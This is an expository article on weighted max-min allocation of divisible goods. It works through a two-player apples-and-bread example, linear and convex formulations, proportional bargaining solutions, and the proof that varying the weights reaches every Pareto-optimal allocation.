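# Weighted max-min allocation of goods among players, and how the weights trace the Pareto frontier

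## Goods, players and Pareto-optimal allocations

The weighted max-min rule divides several goods among several people. It gives each person a numerical weight and picks the division that makes the smallest ratio of utility to weight as large as possible. Economists and game theorists study the rule as a standard of fairness, and engineers use versions of it to share out processors and network links. Much of the interest in the rule comes from the fact that varying the weights produces every efficient division that gives everyone something.

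### Allocations and utilities

There are n players and m goods. A player can be a person, a research group or a program competing for memory. Each good has a fixed supply, and we choose units so that this supply is one unit. The goods are homogeneous, meaning that equal amounts of the same good are interchangeable.

A bundle is a list of m numbers between 0 and 1, the amounts of each good that one player holds. An allocation gives each player a bundle so that, for every good, the players' amounts add up to at most 1. Aziz, He and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Allocation of Divisible Goods under Non-Linear Valuations*, require a total of exactly 1. Allowing leftovers changes little, since nobody gains from them, and it makes the geometry simpler.

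Each player i has a utility function uᵢ, which assigns a number to every bundle. The standard assumptions are that the empty bundle has utility 0 and that a larger bundle never has lower utility than a smaller one. A simple special case is linear utility, in which half of a good is worth half as much as the whole and the value of a bundle is the sum of the values of its parts.

Every allocation produces a list of n utilities, one per player, called a utility vector. The achievable set contains all the utility vectors that some allocation produces. With two players it is a region of the plane, with one player's utility on each axis. Economists usually speak of the "utility possibility set", but they define it in slightly different ways. The University of Pittsburgh lecture *Pareto Optimality and Planner's Problem* (2018) separates the vectors that feasible allocations produce from a larger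 set, which also contains every vector lying below one of those. As Che, Kim and colleagues (2020) point out in *Characterizing Pareto Optima*, both sets have the same Pareto-optimal points, so the difference does not matter here.

An allocation is Pareto-optimal when no other allocation makes someone better off and no one worse off. The utility vectors of all Pareto-optimal allocations form the Pareto frontier. The definition compares each player's utility only with the same player's utility in other allocations, so it does not depend on the scale of anyone's utility. If all of one player's utilities doubled, the same allocations would remain Pareto-optimal. A rule based on the smallest utility does compare different players' utilities, so their scale matters.

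### Apples and bread

Suppose two players, Ann and Bob, divide one unit of apples and one unit of bread. Ann values all the apples at 6 and all the bread at 4. Bob values the apples at 3 and the bread at 7. Both have linear utilities, so a third of the apples is worth 2 to Ann and 1 to Bob. Each player values the whole stock at 10.

Splitting both goods in half gives Ann a utility of 3 + 2 = 5 and Bob a utility of 1.5 + 3.5 = 5. This allocation is not Pareto-optimal, because both players gain if Ann trades her half of the bread for Bob's half of the apples. Ann then has all the apples and a utility of 6, and Bob has all the bread and a utility of 7.

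To find the allocations that are, start with Bob holding everything, at the utility vector (0, 10), with Ann's utility written first. Now raise Ann's utility as cheaply as possible for Bob. Moving all the apples to Ann gives her 6 and costs Bob 3, a price of half a unit of Bob's utility for each unit of Ann's. Moving all the bread gives her 4 and costs him 7, a price of 1.75. Apples are the cheaper way to help Ann, so they go first. As they move from Bob to Ann, the utility vector travels along a straight line from (0, 10) to (6, 7):

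u_Bob = 10 − 0.5 × u_Ann, for u_Ann between 0 and 6.

At (6, 7) the apples have run out. Any further gain for Ann has to come from bread, at the higher price, and the vector moves down a steeper line from (6, 7) to (10, 0):

u_Bob = 7 − 1.75 × (u_Ann − 6), for u_Ann between 6 and 10.

These two segments are the Pareto frontier. A short calculation confirms that no allocation does better. Let Ann receive amounts a of apples and b of bread, and Bob amounts c and d, with a + c ≤ 1 and b + d ≤ 1. Then

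u_Ann + 2 u_Bob = 6(a + c) + 4b + 14d ≤ 6 + 14 = 20,

7 u_Ann + 4 u_Bob = 42a + 12c + 28(b + d) ≤ 42 + 28 = 70.

The upper inequality holds with equality at every point on the flatter segment, and the lower one at every point on the steeper segment. No allocation can raise one player's utility from such a point without reducing the other's, because that would push the left-hand side of the corresponding inequality above its limit.

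The corners of the frontier come from allocations that leave both goods whole. There are four of these:

| Ann gets | Bob gets | Ann's utility | Bob's utility | Pareto-optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | apples and bread | 0 | 10 | yes |
| apples | bread | 6 | 7 | yes |
| bread | apples | 4 | 3 | no |
| apples and bread | nothing | 10 | 0 | yes |

Ann and Bob split exactly one good at each point between the corners. At (3, 8.5) Ann has half of the apples and Bob has everything else. At (8, 3.5) Ann has all the apples and half of the bread.

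This pattern is general. In *Characterizing and Finding the Pareto Optimal Equitable Allocation of Homogeneous Divisible Goods*, Dall'Aglio, Di Luca and Milone (2016) prove that, when utilities are linear and every good is handed out in full, the achievable set is the convex hull of the utility vectors of the whole-good allocations, that is, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them all. If two players share a good, moving a small amount of it to one player gives one new utility vector, and moving the same amount to the other gives a second. The original vector is the midpoint of these two, so it cannot be a corner. For Ann and Bob, the hull is a parallelogram whose corners are the four vectors in the table. Permitting leftovers fills in the area down to the origin, so the achievable set becomes the four-sided region with corners (0, 0), (0, 10), (6, 7) and (10, 0), but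 the frontier does not change.

With two players and more goods, the same procedure moves goods to Ann in increasing order of Bob's loss per unit of Ann's gain, and each different ratio adds a segment to the frontier. With three players, the frontier is a surface made of flat faces. Dall'Aglio et al. sort these faces into six types, according to which goods the players are contesting. For example, a single good that could go to any of the three players produces a triangle, and three goods, each contested by a different pair, produce a hexagon.

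### Weak Pareto optimality

An allocation is weakly Pareto-optimal when no other allocation makes every player strictly better off. Every Pareto-optimal allocation meets this condition, but so do some wasteful ones.

If bread is instead worth nothing to Ann and she receives everything, the utility vector is (6, 0). No allocation can give Ann more than 6, so none makes both players strictly better off, and this one is weakly Pareto-optimal. But giving the bread to Bob yields (6, 7) without making Ann worse off. The achievable set now has a vertical edge from (6, 0) to (6, 7), and only its top point belongs to the Pareto frontier. The example helps explain why Che and colleagues regard weak Pareto optimality as normatively less satisfactory.

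In the original example, the two notions coincide. If some allocation makes Ann better off and leaves Bob as well off as before, Ann must hold something of value in it, and giving Bob a small enough part of that leaves both better off than before. The argument works for any number of players, provided that the goods are divisible, that utilities vary continuously with the amounts, and that everyone puts a positive value on every good. Without the last condition, the two notions can differ. This matters for any rule that compares allocations only by their smallest utility, because it may rank a wasteful allocation equal to a better one.

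### When the achievable set is convex

A set is convex when it contains the straight line between any two of its points, as Ann and Bob's four-sided region does. Divisible goods and concave utilities together guarantee this in general. A utility function is concave when the average of two bundles is worth at least the average of their two utilities. For a single good, this means that each extra slice adds no more than the slice before it. Linear utility is the borderline case, where each slice adds the same.

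This follows from averaging allocations. If each player gets the average of their bundles in two allocations, the result uses no more goods than are available, and by concavity each player's utility is at least the average of their two utilities. If a player's utility is above that average, part of their bundle can be left unused to lower it to the average. So the midpoint of any two achievable utility vectors is achievable, and the same argument with unequal proportions covers the rest of the line segment between them. Che and colleagues state the result for a general set of choices, where they also need a mild continuity condition to ensure that the set contains its boundary.

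Some realistic utility functions are not concave. Aziz and his co-authors give the example of a hall that several community groups share. One group needs at least half of the hall to hold a dinner, and extra space is of no use to it until it has the whole hall and can play the full music system. Its utility jumps twice and is flat in between. They also mention computing tasks that need a minimum amount of processor time or memory to run at all.

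Jumps like these can break convexity. Suppose two groups each need 60 per cent of a hall and value that at 1, with anything less worth 0. The achievable set then contains only (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the halfway point (0.5, 0.5) is missing. Tossing a coin for the hall would give each group an expected utility of 0.5, but one of them would still go without. A good that is worthless to every player unless they get all of it is in effect indivisible, and Aziz and colleagues treat indivisible goods as this special case of their model.

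### The problem of choice

Pareto optimality rules out waste but does not rank the points on the frontier. Ann and Bob's frontier has infinitely many points, including (10, 0), where Ann takes everything, and (0, 10), where Bob does. The equal split at (5, 5) is not Pareto optimal because (6, 7) is better for both players, but that does not justify choosing (10, 0), which is worse for Bob than the equal split. Choosing a point on the frontier requires a further principle about how the players' utilities should relate to each other.

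One way to choose an allocation is to make the smallest utility as large as possible. In fair division, this idea goes back to a 1961 paper by Lester Dubins and Edwin Spanier on dividing a cake, the field's usual stand-in for a single divisible good, such as land, whose parts different people value differently. According to Dall'Aglio and Di Luca (2011), in *Finding maxmin allocations in cooperative and competitive fair division*, Dubins and Spanier showed that a division maximising the smallest utility exists for any completely divisible cake, and that such a division gives everyone the same utility if every piece with value for one player has value for all.

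Dall'Aglio and Di Luca call this the "Rawlsian" division, after John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* appeared a decade after the cake paper. His difference principle, the best-known expression of his concern for the worst off, requires social and economic inequalities to be "to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged". The principle resembles this division but applies to different things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence*, it concerns income, wealth, powers and positions of office, which Rawls calls primary goods, and it serves to choose between whole economic systems that already secure equal basic liberties and fair opportunity. The encyclopedia's *Economics and Economic Justice* reports that economists who took up the maximin criterion after Rawls were slow to notice that he was not talking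 about utilities.

In *Justice as Fairness*, Rawls (1958) at first required only that an inequality work to the advantage of every party, a condition many arrangements could satisfy. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) warned against confusing the maximin criterion for distribution with the maximin rule for decisions under uncertainty, which tells a person to choose the option with the best worst case. He wrote that his reasons for the criterion were independent of the rule. So his arguments cannot simply be carried over to dividing a fixed stock of apples and bread, where the numbers are utilities.

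Plain max-min allocation also treats all players alike, which is not always fair. Dall'Aglio and Di Luca consider players who join forces before the cake is cut, where giving a coalition of three the same utility as a person acting alone seems odd. They divide each coalition's utility by a weight, most intuitively the number of its members, and maximise the smallest of the resulting ratios.

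## The weighted max-min problem

With a positive weight wᵢ for each player i, the weighted max-min rule solves the following problem:

maximise, over all allocations x, the minimum over i of uᵢ(xᵢ) / wᵢ,

where xᵢ is the bundle that player i receives. A player with a weight of 2 needs twice the utility of a player with a weight of 1 to reach the same ratio, so a larger weight means more for that player. The list w = (w₁, …, wₙ) is the weight vector. Only the proportions between the weights matter: doubling all of them halves every ratio and leaves the best allocation where it was.

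Suppose Ann has a weight of 2 and Bob a weight of 1. The equal split gives utilities of (5, 5) and ratios of 2.5 and 5. Giving Ann the apples and Bob the bread gives utilities of (6, 7) and ratios of 3 and 7, which raises the smallest ratio from 2.5 to 3. Ann's ratio is still far below Bob's, and giving her some of his bread would raise it further. To find the best allocation, we need to work out how much bread to move.

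### Replacing the minimum with a floor

A minimum is awkward to maximise directly, because the player who determines it can change from one allocation to the next. The usual remedy is to add one more unknown, t, which acts as a floor under all the ratios:

maximise t, subject to

uᵢ(xᵢ) ≥ wᵢ t for every player i,

and the supply limits: the players' amounts of each good add up to at most 1, and no amount is negative.

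For any fixed allocation, the largest t that meets these constraints is the smallest ratio, so maximising over t and the allocation together solves the original problem.

When utilities are linear, every line of this problem is linear in the unknowns. It is then a linear program, a kind of problem that standard software solves quickly even with many thousands of variables. With a and b for Ann's amounts of apples and bread, and c and d for Bob's, the program for the running example is

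maximise t, subject to

6a + 4b ≥ w_Ann t,

3c + 7d ≥ w_Bob t,

a + c ≤ 1, b + d ≤ 1, and a, b, c, d ≥ 0.

*Competitive Equilibria with Unequal Budgets* (Andelman, Feldman and colleagues, 2021) gives this program for equal weights. Dividing all of a player's values by that player's weight turns the weighted problem into the equal-weight one, so no new method is needed.

A result in the same paper limits how many goods an allocation has to split. An allocation can be drawn as a graph, with a dot for each player and each good, and a line between them whenever the player holds some of the good. The graph has a loop if, for instance, two players each hold some apples and some bread. One of them can then trade a little bread for just enough apples to leave the other exactly as well off. If the allocation is Pareto-optimal, the first player's utility can't change either, because otherwise the swap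 or its reverse would help that player at nobody's expense. They can therefore keep trading until one of them runs out of one of the goods, which removes the loop. Andelman and colleagues prove that every Pareto-optimal allocation has a loop-free counterpart with the same utilities, provided that every player puts a positive value on every good.

A loop-free drawing with n + m dots has at most n + m − 1 lines. Each of the m goods has at least one line, so at most n − 1 lines are left for sharing. Twenty players dividing a thousand goods therefore never need to split more than nineteen of them, whatever the weights.

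### Concave utilities and testing values of t

With concave utilities, the problem is a convex program. The left-hand side of each constraint uᵢ(xᵢ) − wᵢ t ≥ 0 is concave, so the pairs of allocation and t that satisfy all the constraints form a convex set. A solver that finds a local maximum of t has therefore found a global one.

Bisection is another way to find the best t, the largest value for which some allocation gives every player i at least wᵢ t. It starts with a range that must contain the best t and checks whether such an allocation exists at the midpoint. If one does, the best t is at least the midpoint, so bisection keeps the upper half of the range. If none does, the best t is smaller, so it keeps the lower half. It then repeats the test on the half it kept.

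For Ann and Bob with equal weights, the best t lies between 0 and 10, since each of them values the whole stock at 10. The test is easy to do by hand, because apples are the cheaper way to help Ann:

- t = 5 passes, since the equal split reaches it.
- t = 7.5 fails. Ann would need all the apples and 3/8 of the bread, and the remaining 5/8 is worth only 4.375 to Bob.
- t = 6.25 passes. Ann needs all the apples and 1/16 of the bread, which leaves Bob with 6.5625.

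The answer is now between 6.25 and 7.5. Each test halves the range, so twenty tests pin down t to within 0.00001.

Bisection works for some utilities that are not concave. The utilities only have to be quasiconcave, meaning that for every level of utility, the bundles worth at least that much form a convex set. Agrawal and Boyd describe bisection as an efficient way to solve many problems of this type through a sequence of convex programs. Suppose two players share one hour of machine time, and each player's utility is the square of their share in hours, because longer runs are disproportionately useful. This function is convex rather than concave, but a utility of at least 0.25 still means a share of at least half an hour, which is a convex constraint. With equal weights, the test passes up to t = 0.25, where each player gets half an hour.

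### Walking out from the origin

In the floor version of the problem, some allocation gives every player i at least wᵢt exactly when the point t × w = (w₁t, …, wₙt) belongs to the achievable set. This is because players who get more than that can leave part of their bundles unused, which relies on divisible goods and on utilities that vary continuously with the amounts.

As t grows from zero, the point t × w, where w is the weight vector, moves in a straight line from the origin. The line leaves the achievable set at the largest feasible t. Equal weights give the diagonal. With Ann's utility on the horizontal axis, weights (2, 1) for Ann and Bob give a flatter line, which leaves the set closer to Ann's end of the frontier.

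Game theorists arrived at the same construction by studying bargaining, where a group must agree on one utility vector from a set of possible ones. They call it a proportional solution. *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations* (Kalai, 1977) was the first paper to characterise these solutions by axioms, which are conditions that only these solutions satisfy together. *Proportional Bargaining Solutions, Strictly Comprehensive Sets and the Axiom of Continuity* (Carvalho, 2021) defines the solution as the furthest multiple of a fixed vector that still lies in the set, which is where the walk just described ends.

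In *Gradual Negotiations and Proportional Solutions* (Rachmilevitch, 2012), the line starts from the disagreement point, the utilities that the players get if talks fail. This point is the origin if nobody can use the goods without an agreement. If Ann and Bob already had some utility to fall back on, the rule would apply to their gains over that level.

Rachmilevitch does not require the set to be convex, noting that players may have no way to randomise between agreements or may think the matter too important to gamble on. The two machine users' set is not convex, because its frontier bends inwards between (1, 0) and (0, 1). They cannot reach the halfway point (0.5, 0.5), but the diagonal still meets the frontier at (0.25, 0.25).

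Engineers who have to trade off several objectives use the same idea, which they call the Pascoletti–Serafini method. *Individual Minima-Informed Multi-Objective Model Predictive Control for Fixed Point Stabilization* (2025), a paper on automatic control, describes it as shooting a ray from an origin in a direction, both of which the designer can choose. If the ray starts at (0, 7) and runs parallel to Ann's axis, it produces the best outcome for Ann that leaves Bob with at least 7, namely (6, 7). This is the common method of putting a limit on all objectives but one and optimising the remaining one. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026), which compares such methods for designing the layout of material in a structure, points out a practical advantage of a ray whose direction is positive in every objective. A limit can be impossible to meet, as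 when Bob is promised 11, but such a ray still finds a weakly Pareto-optimal outcome from a badly chosen starting point, because t can be negative and the search can move backwards into the set.

### Why the ratios usually come out equal

Every point on the ray gives all players the same ratio. The point where the ray leaves the achievable set solves the problem, but there may be other solutions in which some players get more than their floor. Under a mild condition, no such solutions exist.

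Suppose a solution leaves Bob with a ratio above the minimum. As in the argument about weak Pareto optimality, he can give up a small enough part of what he holds, this time to all the other players. If they all put a positive value on it, their ratios rise while Bob's stays above the old minimum. The smallest ratio then rises, so the allocation was not a solution. Andelman and colleagues prove that all ratios are equal in a solution for linear utilities, equal weights and positive values for every good. The argument carries over to unequal weights, and to any continuous utilities that rise with the amount of every good.

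The condition is that some of one player's utility can always be turned into a gain for any other player. For cakes, this is Dubins and Spanier's condition that a piece with value for one player has value for all, which Dall'Aglio and Di Luca call mutual absolute continuity. Dividing each utility by its weight before drawing the picture, as Dall'Aglio and Di Luca do for coalitions, turns the ray into the diagonal for any weights.

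The gain can be indirect. Suppose Bob holds only bread, which Ann cannot eat, while Carol holds apples and likes both. Bob can give bread to Carol, who passes some apples on to Ann, leaving both women better off. The important property is the shape of the achievable set. Carvalho calls a set strictly comprehensive when its boundary is never parallel to an axis, so that moving along the boundary never lowers one player's utility without raising another's. Rachmilevitch's version of the condition is that Pareto optimality and weak Pareto optimality coincide.

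When the condition holds, Andelman and colleagues show that the solutions are exactly the Pareto-optimal allocations with equal utilities or, with weights, equal ratios. One direction holds much more generally. Ogryczak (2005), in *Multicriteria Models for Fair Resource Allocation*, proves that if a Pareto-optimal utility vector gives everyone the same amount, it is the only one that solves the max-min problem. To prove the weighted version, suppose every player's ratio is t at a Pareto-optimal allocation. Any solution must give each player at least wᵢ t, since otherwise its smallest ratio would be below t. If it gave anyone more, the original allocation would not be Pareto-optimal, so it gives everyone exactly wᵢ t.

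The ratios of utility to weight need not be equal if bread is worthless to Ann. With equal weights, the diagonal leaves the achievable set at (6, 6), on the vertical edge below (6, 7). Ann already has all the apples there, so her utility cannot rise. Bob reaches 6 with 6/7 of the bread, and the smallest utility is the same whether he gets the last seventh or it is wasted. With weights (1, 2), the solution is on the sloping part of the frontier, where the ratios are equal. Whether the ratios are equal can therefore depend on the weights as well as on the players' tastes.

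The max-min rule maximizes the smallest ratio, and equal ratios are a by-product. In the economics textbook chapter *Cardinal Welfarism*, Moulin draws achievable sets in which the best equal outcome is worse for both players than some unequal one. The rule selects the unequal outcome because it raises the lower of the two utilities. For instance, if Ann and Bob could not cut their goods, they would have equal utilities only if both got nothing, and the rule would choose (6, 7).

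Ogryczak warns that in applications the ratios often cannot be equalised. For example, one client of a public service may live far from every possible site for it. Maximising the worst service then means giving that client the best service possible, and how well everyone else is served does not affect the objective. Many solutions may tie, and a solver may return any of them, including wasteful ones. The lexicographic version of the rule breaks such ties.

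### The solutions for Ann and Bob

Both players value both goods, so the rule must lead to the point on the frontier where their utilities are in proportion to the weights. The two inequalities that established the frontier also provide a formula for t. Every allocation satisfies u_Ann + 2 u_Bob ≤ 20 and 7 u_Ann + 4 u_Bob ≤ 70. If both players have at least their floor, then

t ≤ 20 / (w_Ann + 2 w_Bob) and t ≤ 70 / (7 w_Ann + 4 w_Bob).

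The best t is the smaller of the two limits. With equal weights, the limits are 20/3 and 70/11, so t is 70/11, or about 6.36. We then find the allocations by working out how much of each good the players need to reach their utilities.

| Weights (Ann, Bob) | Best t | Utilities (Ann, Bob) | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 70/11 ≈ 6.36 | (70/11, 70/11) ≈ (6.36, 6.36) | all apples, 1/11 of the bread | 10/11 of the bread |
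| (2, 1) | 35/9 ≈ 3.89 | (70/9, 35/9) ≈ (7.78, 3.89) | all apples, 4/9 of the bread | 5/9 of the bread |
| (1, 2) | 4 | (4, 8) | 2/3 of the apples | 1/3 of the apples, all bread |
| (6, 7) | 1 | (6, 7) | all apples | all bread |

Doubling Ann's weight raises her utility by only 22 per cent, from 6.36 to 7.78, and lowers Bob's by 39 per cent. The weights fix the ratio between the two utilities, and the shape of the frontier determines how large they are.

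For two players, Andelman and colleagues' method needs no solver. It sorts the goods by the ratio of the players' values and starts each player from the end of the list that favours them. Both players then take goods at speeds that keep their utilities equal until they meet. In the running example, Ann starts on the apples and Bob on the bread. When Ann finishes the apples, she has a utility of 6 and Bob has 6/7 of the bread. They then share the remaining seventh, and Ann ends up with 1/11 of the bread. For unequal weights, the speeds keep the utilities in the ratio of the weights instead. Sorting is the slowest step, so the method is fast even for very long lists of goods. Any other allocation that gave Ann and Bob the same utilities would also be Pareto-optimal, but in this example there are none.

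### Dividing and multiplying

Authors differ on where to put the weights. Some divide by them, as here. *Designing Truthful Mechanisms for Asymptotic Fair Division* (2025) does so for a different standard, weighted envy-freeness. It compares a player's value for their own bundle, divided by their weight, with their value for another player's bundle, divided by that player's weight. A player with a large weight might be a government agency or a union that is entitled to a fixed fraction of the total.

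Some papers multiply each player's utility by a positive number instead of dividing it by a weight. *Markets Beyond Nash Welfare for Leontief Utilities* (2018), which deals with players who need goods in fixed proportions, uses the smallest of these products in a proof. The two forms are equivalent, with each multiplier equal to one divided by the weight, so a larger weight favors a player and a larger multiplier does the opposite. If (2, 1) are weights, Ann gets 7.78 and Bob 3.89. If they are multipliers, Ann gets 4 and Bob 8, because Ann's utility is doubled and needs to be only half of Bob's for the two products to be equal.

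The effect reverses again when the numbers measure costs, because dividing by a larger number then burdens a player instead of favouring them, as it does with benefits. For example, the textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) presents a function, due to Wierzbicki, that divides the amount by which each objective exceeds a target by a coefficient and minimizes the largest result. Lower objective values are better here, so a larger coefficient allows a larger excess.

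### Weights and units

The rule depends on utility only through the ratios uᵢ/wᵢ, so doubling all of Ann's utility numbers has the same effect as halving her weight. Suppose Ann reports values of 12 for the apples and 8 for the bread, instead of 6 and 4. Her preferences between bundles and the set of Pareto-optimal allocations stay the same. With equal weights, the rule now gives both players a utility of 8, but Ann's 8 is worth 4 in the old units, down from 6.36. Her bundle shrinks to two thirds of the apples, which is the allocation that weights (1, 2) gave in the original units. To undo the change, Ann's weight would have to double too.

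Weights therefore have no meaning until the units of utility are fixed, and equal weights are no more neutral than those units. Rachmilevitch makes the same point in bargaining theory, noting that Kalai's egalitarian solution, the equal-weight case, can change when a player's preferences are represented on a different but equivalent utility scale. One convention is to scale utilities so that every player values the whole stock at the same number. Ann and Bob already do, at 10 each, and applying the convention to the new numbers would bring back 6.36. Whether such a convention makes utilities truly comparable is a separate question, which matters for choosing the weights.

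The dependence on units also gives players an incentive to misreport. Moulin shows that a player gains by understating their utility scale under the egalitarian rule and by overstating it under a rule that maximises the sum of utilities. In one of his examples, people share a radio and each likes only one station. The egalitarian rule gives each station time in inverse proportion to the smallest utility among its fans. If one of two listeners gets a utility of 3 from a full day of their station and the other gets 1, the first listener's station plays for a quarter of the day and the other's for three quarters. The Nash rule, which maximises the product of the utilities, gives each station half the day, whatever the scales.

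The proof in *Markets Beyond Nash Welfare for Leontief Utilities* bounds the loss from using the wrong units. If a rule multiplies the utilities by the wrong factors and then maximises the smallest product, the smallest true utility is at least the best possible smallest utility times the ratio of the smallest factor to the largest. An error of a factor of two in Ann's numbers can therefore reduce the smallest utility by at most half. In the running example, the guarantee is 3.18 and the actual figure is 4. With many players, the loss can come close to the limit. If a hundred people with identical tastes share a single good and one reports doubled numbers, that person receives 1/199 of it instead of 1/100.

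## Why changing the weights reaches every Pareto-optimal allocation

With weights (1, 1), (2, 1), (1, 2) and (6, 7), the rule gave four different points on Ann and Bob's frontier. It can reach any other point where both have positive utility if the weights equal their utilities at that point. For example, weights (3, 8.5) give utilities (3, 8.5), and weights (8, 3.5) give utilities (8, 3.5).

The general result has two parts:

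1. If all weights are positive, every solution of the weighted max-min problem is weakly Pareto-optimal. If the achievable set is also compact, meaning that it is bounded and contains its own boundary, at least one solution is Pareto-optimal.
2. If u* is the utility vector of a Pareto-optimal allocation and all its entries are positive, then with w = u* the rule selects u* and no other utility vector.

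### The proof

If an allocation is not weakly Pareto-optimal, some other allocation gives every player strictly more utility. Because the weights are positive, every player's ratio of utility to weight is also higher in the other allocation, and so is the smallest ratio. The original allocation is therefore not a weighted max-min solution.

Any solution with the largest total utility among all solutions is Pareto-optimal. Compactness guarantees that one exists, because the smallest ratio has a maximum, and total utility has a maximum among the allocations that attain it. Suppose some allocation makes one player better off than this solution does and no one worse off. None of its ratios is lower, so it is also a solution, but its total utility is higher, which contradicts the choice of a solution with the largest total. The same reasoning shows that if all solutions give the same utility vector,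 that vector is on the Pareto frontier.

For the second part, let w = u*, so that every ratio at u* is 1. Any other solution would need a smallest ratio of at least 1, so it would give every player at least as much utility as u* does. If u* is Pareto-optimal, no other feasible utility vector does this, so u* is the only solution. If u* is only weakly Pareto-optimal, the smallest ratio still cannot exceed 1, because that would make every player strictly better off. In that case u* is a solution, but other vectors may tie with it.

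The argument for the second part does not depend on the shape of the achievable set, which need not be convex. The goods can be indivisible and the utilities discontinuous. By contrast, *Folklore in Multi-Objective Optimisation* (Bachtler, 2026) describes the weighted sum rule, which multiplies each utility by a coefficient and maximises the sum, as a typical method that cannot find every Pareto-optimal outcome in general.

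Two people share an hour of machine time, and each has a utility equal to the square of their share. Any division that uses the whole hour is Pareto-optimal, because giving one person more time leaves less for the other. If the first person gets a quarter of an hour, the utilities are 1/16 and 9/16, so weighted max-min with weights of 1 and 9 selects this division. A weighted sum of the utilities with positive coefficients can't select it, because the sum is largest when one person has the whole hour.

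A planner who is free to choose the weights can reach every Pareto-optimal outcome in which everyone gets something, but committing to one weight vector rules out nearly all of them. The result does not help find a good allocation, because the weights that select an outcome are the players' utilities in that outcome.

Tan, Zhao and Xia (2025), in *A class of weighted Tchebycheff preference relations and multi-objective optimization*, illustrate this with two costs that should both be low. The options lie on the line segments from (0, 7/6) to (1, 1) and from (1, 1) to (2, 0), so lowering one cost always raises the other. The rule measures each cost from −0.1, just below its lowest possible value, multiplies the distance by a coefficient and picks the option whose larger product is smallest. With coefficients of 3/2 and 1/2, (1, 1) scores 1.65 and loses to (0, 7/6), which scores about 0.63.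 With equal coefficients, (1, 1) wins.

### When no best allocation exists

If there are finitely many goods in fixed supply and the utilities are continuous, the achievable set is compact. If someone's utility jumps, the set may not be compact, and there may be no solution. Suppose Ann and Bob share a single good, Ann's utility is her share, and Bob's utility is 1 if he has any amount and 0 if he has none. With equal weights, giving Ann 99 per cent makes the smallest ratio 0.99, and giving her 99.9 per cent makes it 0.999. At 100 per cent Bob has nothing and the smallest ratio drops to 0. There is no solution, because some other allocation always has a larger smallest ratio. The only Pareto-optimal allocation gives Ann everything. The groups that need at least 60 per cent of a hall also have jumps in their utilities, but a best allocation exists because they get the higher utility at exactly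 60 per cent.

Unlimited debts can have the same effect. In an example from Chichilnisky and Heal (1991), *Arbitrage and Equilibrium in Economies with Infinitely Many Securities and Commodities*, two traders may hold any negative amount of a good, as investors do when they sell borrowed securities. As the two positions grow without limit in opposite directions, the utility that both traders can have at once rises towards 0 but never reaches it, so there is no highest common utility. The paper notes that this cannot happen with finitely many goods when all holdings are zero or more, as they always are when a fixed stock is divided.

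### Players who get nothing

The points (10, 0) and (0, 10) are on Ann and Bob's frontier, but setting w = u* at either point means dividing by zero. The floor version of the problem avoids the division. When a player's weight is zero, the constraint uᵢ ≥ wᵢ t becomes uᵢ ≥ 0, which always holds, so that player has no floor. With weights (1, 0), the rule maximises Ann's utility and gives (10, 0).

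Under this convention, the second part of the result covers every Pareto-optimal utility vector u* with at least one positive entry. Any utility vector that reaches t = 1 gives at least u*ᵢ to each player with positive weight. Every other player has u*ᵢ = 0 and cannot get less than zero. The vector is therefore at least as large as u* in every entry, and the earlier argument applies.

One could instead give Bob a tiny positive weight. With divisible goods, the outcome then approaches (10, 0) as his weight shrinks. But if the goods are indivisible, only a weight of exactly zero leads to (10, 0). Even if Bob's weight is one millionth of Ann's, (10, 0) has a smallest ratio of zero because Bob gets nothing, so the rule picks (6, 7).

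### A bent copy of the simplex

Since only the proportions between the weights matter, we can scale them to add up to 1. For two players, the possible weight vectors form a line segment, running from all the weight on Ann to all the weight on Bob. For three players they form a triangle, and for four a tetrahedron. Each of these shapes is called a simplex, with equal weights at its centre and all the weight on one player at each corner.

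Suppose that utility can always pass between players, the condition under which the ratios in a solution are equal. Suppose also that the achievable set is compact and that some allocation gives every player something. Then the weight simplex and the Pareto frontier correspond one to one. Each weight vector leads to exactly one point, where its ray from the origin leaves the achievable set. Different weight vectors lead to different points because their rays meet only at the origin. By the second part of the result, every point on the frontier has a weight vector that leads to it, with zero weights for the players who get nothing there.

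The match is also continuous, meaning that a small change in the weights makes only a small change in the utilities. Let t be the best value for weights w, and suppose each weight changes by at most 1 per cent. An allocation that gave each player at least wᵢt still gives each of them at least t/1.01 times their new weight, so the best value falls by no more than about 1 per cent. The same argument with the old and new weights swapped shows that it rises by no more than about 1 per cent. These bounds on t hold for any achievable set, even a finite one. When the ratios of utility to weight are equal across players, each player's utility is wᵢt, so it changes by at most about 2 per cent.

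Comparing weights by percentage doesn't work at the edge of the simplex, where some weight is zero and any positive weight is infinitely many times larger. Chichilnisky and Heal (1993), in *Competitive Equilibrium in Sobolev Spaces without Bounds on Short Sales*, prove continuity over the whole simplex, including the edges. They assume that utilities are continuous and strictly increasing and that every player values any fraction of the total stock. For models with unlimited debts, they add a condition that stops utility from growing without bound. Under these assumptions, every ray from the origin contains a Pareto-optimal point, and the frontier is closed. As the weights approach an edge, the points they select can therefore approach only a frontier point on the limiting ray, and that ray contains just one.

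The frontier is therefore a bent copy of the simplex. For two players, it is a continuous curve from one player's best outcome to the other's. For three, it is a curved triangle, and at each corner one player gets everything. When utilities are linear, the frontier consists of flat faces, and the triangles and hexagons that Dall'Aglio, Di Luca and Milone catalogued fit together to form this surface.

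Economists use the points of the simplex to index efficient outcomes. Chichilnisky and Heal do this to prove that a market has an equilibrium, a set of prices at which everyone can just afford the bundle they want. For each point, they take the best allocation along its ray and the associated prices, and compare the value of each person's bundle with the value of what that person owned at the start. A fixed-point theorem then yields a point at which the two values match for everyone. Their model allows infinitely many goods, but with k people they search only over k proportions that add up to 1. They attribute the method to Negishi.

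### When many weights lead to one allocation

If players cannot always transfer utility to each other, different weights can give the same Pareto-optimal allocation. Suppose Ann wants only apples and Bob wants only bread, and each values the whole of their favourite good at 10. The achievable set is a square, and its frontier is the single point (10, 10), which is a solution for every positive weight vector.

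With equal weights, (10, 10) is the only solution. With weights (2, 1), the best t is 5, because Ann cannot get more than 10. Bob's floor is then only 5, so any allocation that gives Ann all the apples and Bob at least half of the bread is a solution, even if the rest is wasted.

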